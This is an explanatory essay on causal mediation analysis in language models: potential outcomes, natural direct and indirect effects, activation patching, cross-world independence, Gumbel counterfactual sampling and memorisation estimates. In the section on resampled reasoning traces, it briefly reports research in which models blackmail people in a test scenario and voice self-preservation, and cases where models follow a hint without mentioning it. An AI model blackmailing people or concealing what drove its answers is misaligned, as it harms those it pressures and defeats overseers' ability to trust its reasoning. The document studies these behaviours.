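# Single-prompt counterfactuals and averaging over prompts in neural network mediation analysis

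## Causal effects, mediation and patching a network

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure both by acting on the arteries and by helping the patient sleep, and a doctor may want to know how much each contributes. Statisticians and epidemiologists developed the method for such cases. Since about 2020, researchers have also used it on neural networks, mostly language models. There, the cause is an edit to the prompt, the outcome is the model's prediction of the next word, and the mediator is a component inside the model.

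Researchers who patch a network must choose whether to report the effect on one prompt or the average effect over many. In a drug trial, they usually have to report an average, because they can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug at the same time.

### One patient, two outcomes

Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), which builds on the work of the statistician Donald Rubin, defines a unit as anything a cause can act on, such as a patient, a household or a plot of land. Each unit has one potential outcome for every treatment it could receive. This is the value the outcome would take under that treatment, whether or not the unit ever receives it. The unit-level effect is the difference between two potential outcomes of the same unit, Y₁(u) − Y₀(u), where u is the unit, 1 is the treatment and 0 is the alternative. An effect is always relative to an alternative.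 For a drug, the alternative could be no drug or another drug.

Suppose Maria takes a blood pressure pill and her reading that evening is 128. Without the pill it would have been 140, so the pill's effect on her is −12. But because she took the pill, nobody can observe the 140. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. An observer can see at most one of a unit's potential outcomes, and so can never see the effect itself.

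Holland describes two solutions to the problem. The "scientific" solution fills in the missing number by assumption. Maria's doctor could use her reading from Monday, before the pill, in place of the missing 140. That works if her untreated reading would have been the same on either day (temporal stability) and if going untreated and being measured on Monday did not affect Tuesday's result (causal transience). Or the doctor could use the reading of an untreated patient who resembles Maria, assuming that the two have the same potential outcomes (unit homogeneity). Laboratory scientists routinely make such assumptions about carefully prepared specimens, as everyone does about light switches. None of these assumptions can be tested, and they are often implausible when applied to patients.

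The "statistical" solution estimates the average effect across patients instead of the effect on Maria. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, E[Y₁ − Y₀] = E[Y₁] − E[Y₀], and the right-hand side can be estimated without observing both outcomes for the same person. The average outcome among patients who get the pill estimates E[Y₁], and the average among those who go without it estimates E[Y₀]. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because a patient's group is then unrelated to how that patient would respond.

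The average effect may not match the effect on any individual. If the pill lowers the reading by 20 in half the patients and raises it by 10 in the other half, the average effect is −5, though no patient has that effect. Holland warns that for someone who cares about a particular unit, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it". The average does apply to every unit if the effect is the same for all of them. Researchers can partly check that assumption by splitting the population into subgroups. If the subgroup averages differ, the effect isn't constant, but matching averages don't prove that it is, because variation within the subgroups could cancel out.

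### Effects that pass through a mediator

The standard definitions of direct and indirect effects come from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Pearl's example is a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Part of the drug's effect on the disease therefore runs through the aspirin, the mediator.

The natural direct effect (NDE) for one patient is the change in outcome, compared with not getting the drug, when the patient gets the drug but takes the dose of aspirin they would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change when the patient doesn't get the drug but takes the dose of aspirin they would have taken with it. These effects are called "natural" because the patient's own habits set the dose. If an experimenter instead fixes the same dose for everyone, the result is what Pearl calls a controlled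 effect, which can differ from the natural one. For example, if a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only alongside aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug the patient would take no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. The controlled direct effect would be nonzero if the aspirin were fixed at a positive dose.

In people, these quantities are even harder to determine than an ordinary unit-level effect. Calculating the NIE requires the outcome of an untreated patient at a dose that could be observed only by treating the same patient. Pearl shows that researchers can still estimate the averages, but only under extra assumptions about how the variables are related.

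Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the definitions to language models. They took prompts such as "The nurse said that" and replaced "nurse" with "man". In one example, the ratio of the model's probability of "he" to its probability of "she" rose from about 0.14 to about 13.1. They then asked how much of such a shift passed through single neurons or attention heads. Holland's problem doesn't arise here because researchers can measure and set a network's variables exactly, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues stress in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Vig and colleagues report proportional changes, while the definitions below use plain differences, as Pearl's do.

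### Patching a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the last word can, for example, use information from an earlier name. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes each position separately. Both the heads and the MLP add their output to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to logits. GPT-2 small, an old model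 that researchers still favour because of its size, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

Measuring an effect requires reducing the model's output to one number. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than other measures because components add to the residual stream, so each one contributes roughly linearly to the logit difference. In contrast, they estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference can rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell, and a patch that merely damages the model can cause the latter.

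Researchers intervene on a component of the model by activation patching. They pick a clean prompt x and a counterfactual prompt x′ (called a "corrupted prompt" in many papers) that differs from x in some respect, run the model on one of them, and save the component's output. They then run the model on the other prompt, replace the component's output with the saved value, and recompute everything downstream. Y(x, M(x′)) denotes the logit difference when the model runs on x while the mediator M has the value it takes on x′. An unpatched run on x gives Y(x, M(x)).

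In an invented example, the clean prompt is "Anna and Peter went to the park. Peter threw the ball to", and the correct next word is "Anna". The counterfactual prompt is "Anna and Peter went to the park. Anna threw the ball to", and the correct next word is "Peter". The mediator is a single attention head, and the outcome in every run is the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Peter".

| Run | Who throws the ball in the prompt | Prompt that supplies the head's output | Logit difference |
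|---|---|---|---|
| Y(x, M(x)) | Peter | clean | 3.2 |
| Y(x′, M(x′)) | Anna | counterfactual | −2.8 |
| Y(x, M(x′)) | Peter | counterfactual | 1.2 |
| Y(x′, M(x)) | Anna | clean | −0.3 |

Three effects follow from the four runs:

- Total effect: Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)) = −2.8 − 3.2 = −6.0
- NDE: Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x)) = −0.3 − 3.2 = −3.5
- NIE: Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)) = 1.2 − 3.2 = −2.0

The edit moves the prediction six logits away from "Anna", and changing only this head while leaving the prompt alone moves it two. The NDE and NIE add up to −5.5, not −6, because direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total effect. Conventions vary between papers. Teaching slides from the University of Washington define the indirect effect with the treatment already in place, as Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x)), which here would be −2.5. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field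 by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), subtracts in the opposite order, so its indirect effects have the opposite sign.

The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda use "noising" for putting a counterfactual activation into the clean run, as in the NIE, and "denoising" for putting a clean activation into the counterfactual run. Noising tests whether the model needs the component to maintain its behaviour, while denoising tests whether the component is enough to restore it. If either of two heads is enough to maintain the behaviour, noising one changes nothing because the other keeps its clean value. An NIE of zero is therefore weak evidence that a head plays no part in the behaviour.

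Vig and colleagues treat the sentence as the unit and edit it by a fixed rule. When the edit can vary, it makes more sense to count the clean prompt and its counterfactual prompt together as one unit, because the same clean prompt can give different effects with different counterfactuals. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" identifies components that deal with the landmark. Patching between the Colosseum prompt and its Italian translation instead identifies components that track the language. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends making the counterfactual prompt by swapping in similar tokens, so that it remains the kind of text the model could encounter anyway.

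### Three tasks, and circuits for them

Much of the evidence on averaging comes from three small tasks. The Anna and Peter pair belongs to indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). A sample prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". They generated their prompts from 15 templates, which are fixed sentence frames that a program fills with different names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. For counterfactual prompts, they put three unrelated names into the same template.

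The subject-verb agreement task tests whether a model predicts a verb that matches its subject in number. The prompt "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and the counterfactual prompt "The key on the cabinet" by "is". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) scores the task by the total probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the total for verbs that don't.

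The greater-than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should favour two-digit endings above 32. Every prompt follows this template, with one of 120 nouns in place of "war" and varying years. The counterfactual prompt changes the last two digits of the start year to 01, which makes almost any ending valid. The score is the probability of valid endings minus the probability of invalid ones, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%. *Beyond Patching* (November 2026) still uses both greater-than and subject-verb agreement, though they are old tasks by the standards of the field.

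Researchers usually want to find a circuit, a subgraph of the network's components and connections that carries out the behaviour, rather than just a list of influential heads. The nodes are typically attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from one node to another that takes its output as input. Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI contains 26 attention heads. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and patching them one by one is slow, so gradient methods such as EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) approximate the result from a handful of passes through the network.

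A proposed circuit then has to pass a test of faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour when the rest of the network is patched. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues run the model on clean prompts but give every edge outside the circuit its value from the counterfactual prompt. If m is the score of this patched model, b the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ its score on counterfactual prompts, faithfulness is

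(m − b′) / (b − b′).

A value of 1 means the circuit recovers the whole difference between the two prompts, and 0 means it recovers none. In the Anna and Peter example, a circuit that kept the logit difference at 2.6 would score (2.6 + 2.8) / (3.2 + 2.8) = 0.9. The tests vary in detail, and Wang and colleagues, for instance, replace the components outside the circuit with average activations instead of activations from one counterfactual prompt. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) write the same ratio for a single prompt pair, so faithfulness can be either a unit-level quantity or an average.

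Wu and colleagues compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in either. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) also uses it, for greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. Two circuits of 200 edges with 100 in common share half their edges, but their Jaccard index is only 100/300, or about 0.33. The index also counts every edge equally, regardless of how much it contributes, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found that high overlap with a known circuit did not guarantee high faithfulness.

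## What changes when every counterfactual run can be computed

In the Anna and Peter example, one unit has four known potential outcomes, while Maria, who took the blood pressure pill, has only one. Vig and colleagues wrote that Holland's problem doesn't affect their method because they "can manufacture outputs from the model under any conceivable interventions".

The same goes for computer programs in general, as Brady Neal explains in his blog post *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference*. If a researcher trains a network, changes only the learning rate (the size of each training step) and trains it again, the difference in test error is a unit-level effect. Researchers disagree about whether to average such effects over prompts, but they all assume they can compute each effect for a network with fixed weights.

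McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe the difficulties of causal analysis on neural networks as "almost the opposite" of the usual ones. An epidemiologist who studies smoking, blood pressure and heart attacks knows what each variable means, but not exactly how they depend on each other, and can rarely intervene. McGrath and colleagues knew the value of every parameter in the 7-billion-parameter language model they studied, could read every internal variable and could intervene as often as they liked. But the parameters have no obvious meaning, and it's unclear how best to group them into components. The researchers settled for whole layers, which they thought were probably too coarse. Computing a component's effect exactly therefore doesn't show whether it was the right component to study.

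### Exact effects on one prompt

Maria's doctor could use her Monday reading only by assuming temporal stability and causal transience. Both assumptions are true for a network with fixed weights, because a forward pass doesn't change the weights. The clean prompt gives a logit difference of 3.2 whether the researcher runs it before or after the counterfactual prompt. People are different because, as Neal notes, someone who gets one treatment, waits and then gets another has had a compound treatment made up of the whole sequence.

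Researchers don't need randomisation either. Trials use it to prevent confounding. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the treated group may do worse even though the drug helps. Comparing two runs of the same unit avoids this problem because there are no separate groups that could differ. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, make the argument formally for a network's inputs. The inputs are the only causes of the output and the researcher observes all of them, so no hidden common cause can distort the comparison. The usual definitions also average over random noise, but this is unnecessary here because the output is a deterministic function of the inputs.

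Mediators also complicate studies of people, because randomising the drug doesn't randomise who takes aspirin. Patients who take aspirin may have worse headaches or worry more about their health, and either could affect their recovery. In activation patching, the researcher sets the head's output directly and leaves the rest of the input to later layers unchanged.

These effects are exact for the network but may not hold in the real world. Kancheti and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts body mass index from people's habits. If the training data cover only very active runners, who eat a lot and are fit, the network may learn that eating more goes with a lower index. A researcher who raises the calorie intake in the input will then correctly measure a fall in the network's prediction, even though eating more doesn't make people thinner.

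### Outcomes that mix two worlds

In Pearl's drug example, the natural indirect effect depends on Y(x, M(x′)), the outcome for an untreated patient who takes the aspirin dose they would have taken on the drug. Nobody can observe this outcome. Pearl points out that two randomised groups can't substitute for it, because the dose has to match each individual.

Statisticians can still try to estimate the average. Let x be no drug, x′ the drug and m a dose of aspirin. By the ordinary rules of probability,

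E[Y(x, M(x′))] = Σₘ E[Y(x, m) | M(x′) = m] · P(M(x′) = m).

The last factor is the share of patients who take dose m when on the drug, which researchers can observe in the treated group. The other factor is the average outcome without the drug at dose m, but only among patients who would take dose m if on the drug. Researchers can't pick those patients out of an untreated group.

The standard way around this is to assume cross-world independence, meaning that Y(x, m) is independent of M(x′) for every m. Knowing how much aspirin a patient would take on the drug then doesn't help predict how they would do without the drug at any given aspirin dose. (Pearl requires this only within groups of patients who share certain background characteristics.) The awkward factor becomes E[Y(x, m)], which researchers can estimate by withholding the drug and assigning the aspirin dose at random. *Graphical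 models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls the assumption the "missing link" that lets researchers combine the two experiments.

The assumption can change the result a great deal. Suppose half of all patients would take aspirin if they were on the drug. In a trial without the drug, half the patients recover if they get aspirin and half recover if they don't. Cross-world independence then gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50% recovery. But if the patients who would take aspirin on the drug are exactly those who recover with aspirin, and the others are exactly those who recover without it, the true figure is 100%. If the match is reversed, it's 0%. All three populations can produce the same trial results, however many patients take part.

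Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, construct a case in which the cross-world independence assumption is false but no experiment on the treatment, mediator and outcome could show it. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, call the assumption "impossible to verify, even in principle" without other assumptions that are just as problematic. Statisticians still disagree about it, and *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls it the most controversial of the independence assumptions behind mediation analysis.

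Andrews and Didelez also show how the assumption could fail in practice. In their example, knee replacement surgery may improve older people's quality of life partly by helping them walk faster. They imagine a gene that damages the knee and slows walking. Surgery removes that effect, because the new joint is artificial, but the gene also makes surgical scars heal badly, which lowers quality of life. The gene therefore affects quality of life but not walking speed in people who had surgery, and affects quality of life only through walking speed in people who didn't, so researchers would find no confounding in either group. But a patient's quality of life after surgery and their walking speed had they not had it both depend on the gene, so the two aren't independent.

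They then simulated this case with a yes-or-no measure of quality of life. At the plausible settings that gave the largest error, the true average NDE of surgery was −5.5 percentage points, while the standard formula gave −1.7. Without the assumption of cross-world independence, even unlimited data would only have placed the NDE between −42.4 and +56.6 points.

Sometimes a different experiment can help. Robins and Richardson discuss an example from Pearl in which nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, while the other toxins in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. People who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of non-smokers but would still be exposed to the other toxins. Researchers could observe the mixed outcome directly in a trial of such cigarettes. This works only if they can split the treatment into parts that act through separate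 paths and know that the split is right.

Robins and Richardson also describe how to observe a mixed outcome without splitting the treatment. Researchers would withhold the treatment, record the mediator, return each person to their original state, and then treat them with the mediator set to the recorded value. This is usually impossible, most obviously when the outcome is death. But researchers do this in activation patching, because a network starts every run in the same state. In the Anna and Peter example, one patched run gave Y(x, M(x′)) = 1.2 without an independence assumption.

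Being able to compute every counterfactual run is especially useful for transformers. Even Pearl's assumptions aren't enough to determine the average NIE when the treatment affects a third variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome. This is the case for most attention heads beyond the first layer, because the edit to the prompt changes what the earlier layers add to the residual stream, and both the head and the later layers depend on that. If researchers could run each prompt only once, as a doctor can treat a patient only once, they generally couldn't work out the head's average NIE from any number of runs. With patching, they can compute it by keeping the earlier layers at their clean values and giving the head the output it had on the counterfactual prompt.

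### Counting who is helped and who is harmed

Suppose 60% of patients in a randomised trial recover with a treatment and 40% recover without it. The average effect is 20 percentage points. Some patients may recover only with the treatment (helped), and others only without it (harmed). If b is the share who would recover either way, the treatment helps 60% − b of patients and harms 40% − b. The trial doesn't determine b, which could be anything from 0% to 40%, so the treatment might help 20% of patients and harm nobody, or help 60% and harm 40%.

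| | Fewest harmed | Outcomes independent | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Helped | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| Harmed | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| Recover neither way | 40% | 24% | 0% |

So the treatment helped between 20% and 60% of patients and harmed between 0% and 40%. The share helped is always 20 points higher than the share harmed, but a larger trial wouldn't narrow either range. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that even a randomised trial can't determine the probability of benefit without strong, untestable assumptions, and that people often misunderstand this.

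Information about the patients can narrow the ranges. Suppose half the patients are young, and 90% of them recover with the treatment and 20% without it. Among the older half, 30% recover with it and 60% without it. The overall rates are still 60% and 40%, but applying the same arithmetic to each age group and averaging the results shows that the treatment helped between 35% and 55% of patients and harmed between 15% and 35%. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025), citing Kallus's *What's the Harm?* (2022), gives the condition for determining the harmed share exactly: within each group of patients with the same recorded characteristics, the outcome must be the same for everyone with the treatment or the same for everyone without it.

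A trial will rarely meet that condition, but a network always does, because the recorded characteristic can be the prompt pair itself, and each pair has only one outcome under each intervention. Say a researcher patches a head on 1,000 prompts, and the model gets 400 right before the patch and 600 after it. Comparing the two answers on each prompt might show that 350 changed from wrong to right and 150 from right to wrong. The researcher can then read the 150 prompts that the model got wrong only after the patch and look for something they have in common.

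Effects measured on a scale, such as changes in blood pressure or logit difference, raise the same issue. The variance of the unit-level effects is

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀).

Researchers can estimate the first two terms from a trial, but the covariance depends on pairs of outcomes that nobody sees together. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, the standard deviation of the pill's effects could be anywhere from 0, if the pill has the same effect on everyone, to 20. With a network, the researcher can calculate the standard deviation of the effects directly, or plot every effect and see whether a few prompts account for most of the average.

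Researchers can also check whether two effects vary together from prompt to prompt, which the average of each effect can't show. McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts and found that later layers often made up for part of the loss. For each prompt, they compared the layer's direct effect on the right answer's logit with how much later layers compensated. At layer 23 of 32, where the relationship was strongest, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation.

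### Reasons to average anyway

Researchers who average over prompts already have the individual effects, so they need a reason to average other than missing data. Vig and colleagues define the total effect for a single prompt but the NDE and NIE as averages over prompts, whereas McGrath and colleagues define every effect for a single prompt and plot the individual results alongside the average.

Sometimes the average is what people want to know. Holland gives the example of a state education director who must choose one reading programme for all first graders. The director wants the programme that raises average scores the most, and would still want it after learning its effect on each child. A developer who plans to permanently remove a head from a model is in a similar position, since the change will apply to every prompt the model gets.

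Averaging also leaves researchers with far fewer numbers to read. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching each of them on 1,000 prompts gives 144,000 indirect effects, and patching each of its 32,491 edges gives more than 32 million. Researchers also usually need one number per head to rank heads by importance, or one per model to compare the same behaviour in two models. The mean can serve as that number, but so can the median or the share of prompts on which the effect is positive.

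The other main reason to average is to generalise. Researchers usually want to know about more prompts than they can run, such as every sentence of the same kind as the Anna and Peter prompt. They can treat the prompts they ran as a sample and use the average to estimate the effect across the rest, with a standard error to show its precision. In a network, that error comes only from the choice of prompts, whereas in a trial it reflects both the choice of patients and the missing outcome for each of them.

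## Counterfactuals that still cannot be observed

The effects in the Anna and Peter example were exact because the network's weights stayed fixed, the outcome was a logit difference, and the researcher had chosen one counterfactual prompt. Without those conditions, Holland's problem partly returns. Even when they hold, a run that can be computed may reveal little about how the network normally works.

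### Sampled text

To write text, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. The prompt determines the probabilities but not the text, so what the model would have written on a different prompt also depends on the random draws.

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, A and B, and A has a probability of 0.5 on x and 0.6 on x′. The program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes A if u is below A's probability. If both runs use the same u, the edit changes the token only when u falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens 10% of the time. If each run draws its own number, the tokens differ with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 50%. If the run on x uses u and the run on x′ uses 1 − u, the tokens differ 90% of the time.

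Statisticians call a rule for pairing the draws a coupling. All three couplings give the same probabilities on each prompt and the same average effect, a rise of 10 percentage points for A. In the drug trial with recovery rates of 60% and 40%, the pairing of outcomes was a fact about the patients that nobody could see, but here someone has to choose how to pair the draws.

With two tokens, one plausible assumption is enough to choose among the three couplings. This assumption, called monotonicity, is that an edit that makes A more likely should never turn an A into a B. Only the shared number satisfies it. With three or more tokens, monotonicity isn't enough, because any of several tokens could replace the original one. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, encountered this problem when they tried to infer what would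 have happened to individual hospital patients under a different treatment policy. Their example has four outcomes, which could equally be four tokens.

The program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and outputs the token whose segment contains the random number. The order of the segments is arbitrary.

| Token | Probability on x | Probability on x′ | Stretch on x′, order 1-2-3-4 | Stretch on x′, order 1-2-4-3 |
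|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

On x, token 2 covers the range from 0.25 to 0.50 in both orders. So if the model wrote token 2 on x, the random number was in that range, and the same number on x′ gives token 3 in one order and token 4 in the other. The order doesn't affect any probability, so no amount of output data could favour one answer. The first answer is also odd, because token 3 replaces token 2 even though the edit made token 3 less likely and left token 2 as likely as before.

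Oberst and Sontag exclude such cases with a condition they call counterfactual stability. If the model wrote token i, then token j can replace it only if j's probability grew by a larger factor than i's did, p′ⱼ/pⱼ > p′ᵢ/pᵢ. In the example, only token 4 qualifies. They show that Gumbel-max sampling meets the condition. The program draws a separate noise value for each token from the Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and writes the token with the highest total. Sampling this way reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. For the counterfactual, the program keeps the noise values and swaps in the probabilities from x′. A model that wrote token 2 on x would then write token 2 again about 77% of the time and token 4 otherwise.

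Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, used the method on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The model had written a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and ends up alone and full of regret. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. With fresh noise, the new story departed from the old one after a few words. With the original noise, it followed the old one almost word for word until the captain sighted the island, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. With fresh noise, it would have been impossible to tell whether the new name or the new noise had changed the ending.

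If nobody saved the noise, researchers can draw noise values that are consistent with the text the model wrote. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) used this method to check an edit to GPT2-XL's weights that was meant to change only the Louvre's location, from Paris to Rome. In one rewritten sentence, the museum moved to Rome, but its founding date also changed from 1308 to 1108, and the founder changed to a Pope Hadrian.

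These results depend on the choice of Gumbel noise. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the noise must be Gumbel if each token's score is its logit plus independent noise. They defend that assumption mainly by precedent, since psychologists have long modelled human choices that way, and they accept that there are other natural choices. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal's argument that counterfactual stability must be justified for each specific application and sometimes permits the counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

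The sampler is also a computer program, so running it with the same seed (the number that fixes its random draws) on x and x′ gives a definite counterfactual for that software and seed. The same weights with different sampling software could give a different one. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) describes a sampler that draws an exponential random number for each token and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number, which is mathematically equivalent to Gumbel-max sampling. Sharing a seed across questions can also make their answers move together. When Qwen2.5-7B answered many multiple-choice questions with one seed, its answers shifted towards the same letters. The shares of A, B, C and D varied between rounds 11.8 times as much as they did after the researchers shuffled the answers across rounds, compared with 1.03 times for independent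 draws.

### Resampled reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so one different token near the start can lead to a different answer thousands of tokens later. Most researchers who study these traces generate many continuations under each condition and compare the two distributions of answers, rather than trying to match the random draws.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, took ten hard maths questions that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each, averaging 144 sentences per trace. To measure a sentence's importance, they ran the model 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that the second set of runs generated a replacement. They kept only the replacements that differed in meaning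 from the original. The importance score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of final answers, which is zero if the distributions match and grows as they separate.

By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than sentences that did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the trace and forces an immediate answer, had ranked calculations highest. The two methods use different counterfactuals, since a model that continues freely may still do a missing calculation later, while a model forced to answer cannot.

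An idea deleted from a reasoning trace can come back later in the trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until a sentence's content no longer appeared anywhere in the trace. They used a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail, with 20 traces for each of four models. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected whether the model blackmailed anyone (a KL divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects.

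Macar and colleagues also analyzed mediation in text. The input x is a multiple-choice question, x′ is the same question with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the mediator is the chain of thought. They took traces where the model followed the hint without mentioning it, pasted the first few sentences of each after the unhinted question, and sampled 100 continuations. This is again Y(x, M(x′)), but Y is now a distribution. Across 40 questions, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they pasted in more of the trace, so the hint seems to have worked through many slightly biased steps.

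Sampling adds a second average, over random draws, even when there is only one prompt, and this brings back sampling error. With 100 continuations, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points. A 3-point effect on a single prompt would be indistinguishable from sampling error. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used 100 generations per model for each of 50 queries, with and without a hint inserted into the reasoning, for a total of 45,000 generations across three models.

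Researchers can avoid the sampling by keeping the text fixed. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) removes parts of a trace and measures how this affects the later sentences the model actually wrote. The paper argues that resampling takes a lot of compute and is less informative about the trace at hand. That's fair, but the two methods answer different questions. Removal measures how strongly a passage supported the words that followed, while resampling measures what the model would have done without the passage.

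### Many edits of one prompt

Even if the outcome is a logit difference and nothing is random, the researcher still has to choose the counterfactual prompt. In the Anna and Peter example, the head's NIE was −2.0 when the edit had Anna throw the ball instead of Peter. But the researcher could have had Maria throw it, or replaced all the names. Suppose the NIEs for those edits were −0.7 and −1.5. None of the three numbers is the head's true effect on the clean prompt. The head's output may point the model to the wrong name when Anna throws the ball, but the head may contribute nothing when Maria throws it, because neither of the first two names is repeated.

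A prompt has no standard alternative to compare it with, whereas a drug usually has an obvious one, such as the standard treatment. A researcher can report the effect for one x′ or average the effects over several. In this case, the average is −1.4 if the three edits count equally. With averaging, even a "single-prompt" effect is an average, and the researcher has to choose which edits to include and how to weight them.

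*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) lists further options that don't need a matching prompt. Researchers can set a component to its mean value over a sample of ordinary text, to its value on an unrelated input, or to zero. Mueller notes that most regard zero as unprincipled unless it is the component's resting value. Others add random noise, and the amount of noise can also affect which components seem to matter.

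Patching in the mean value can give a different result from averaging the effects of many patches. If a head outputs +1 on half of the counterfactual prompts and −1 on the other half, and later layers respond only to the output's absolute value, then each patch produces a response of 1, and so the average response is 1. Patching in the mean output, 0, produces no response. In general, E[Y(x, M(x′))] and Y(x, E[M(x′)]) are equal only if the rest of the network responds linearly.

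### Networks trained on other data

Patching can't show how a network would have turned out if it had been trained on different data. Suppose a language model can recite a paragraph from its training set. It may have memorised the paragraph, or the paragraph may be so predictable that any good model could complete it. To tell which, a researcher would need a version of the model trained without that paragraph, which doesn't exist.

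Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, treat this explicitly as Holland's problem. The unit is now a passage of training text, the treatment is training on it, and the outcome is the log-probability the model gives it. If Y_c(x; g) is the outcome at checkpoint c when the model trained on passage x at step g, and ∞ means that it never did, memorisation is

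Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞).

Only the first term is observable for a passage in the training data. Lesci and colleagues point out that the common test of whether a model can complete a passage from its opening words in effect sets the second term to zero. This is Holland's scientific solution. It is reasonable for a long and unusual passage but fails for a cliché. Lesci and colleagues prefer the statistical solution and estimate averages over groups of passages that the model saw at about the same time.

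Their method, difference-in-differences, comes from economics. In an invented example, a group's average log-probability rises from −310 just before the model trains on it to −295 at a later checkpoint, a gain of 15. Over the same period, text that the model never trains on goes from −312 to −306, a gain of 6. The estimated memorisation is 15 − 6 = 9. This assumes that the group would also have gained 6 if the model had not trained on it, which nobody can check directly. Comparing the group with the other text only at the later checkpoint would have given 11, because the group was easier to predict from the start.

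They applied this to Pythia, a family of models with publicly available checkpoints, using about 14,000 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones. Larger models memorised more and for longer, and at the end of the first pass through the data, memorisation was strongest for the most recent passages. These findings describe groups of passages and don't establish whether Pythia memorised any particular one.

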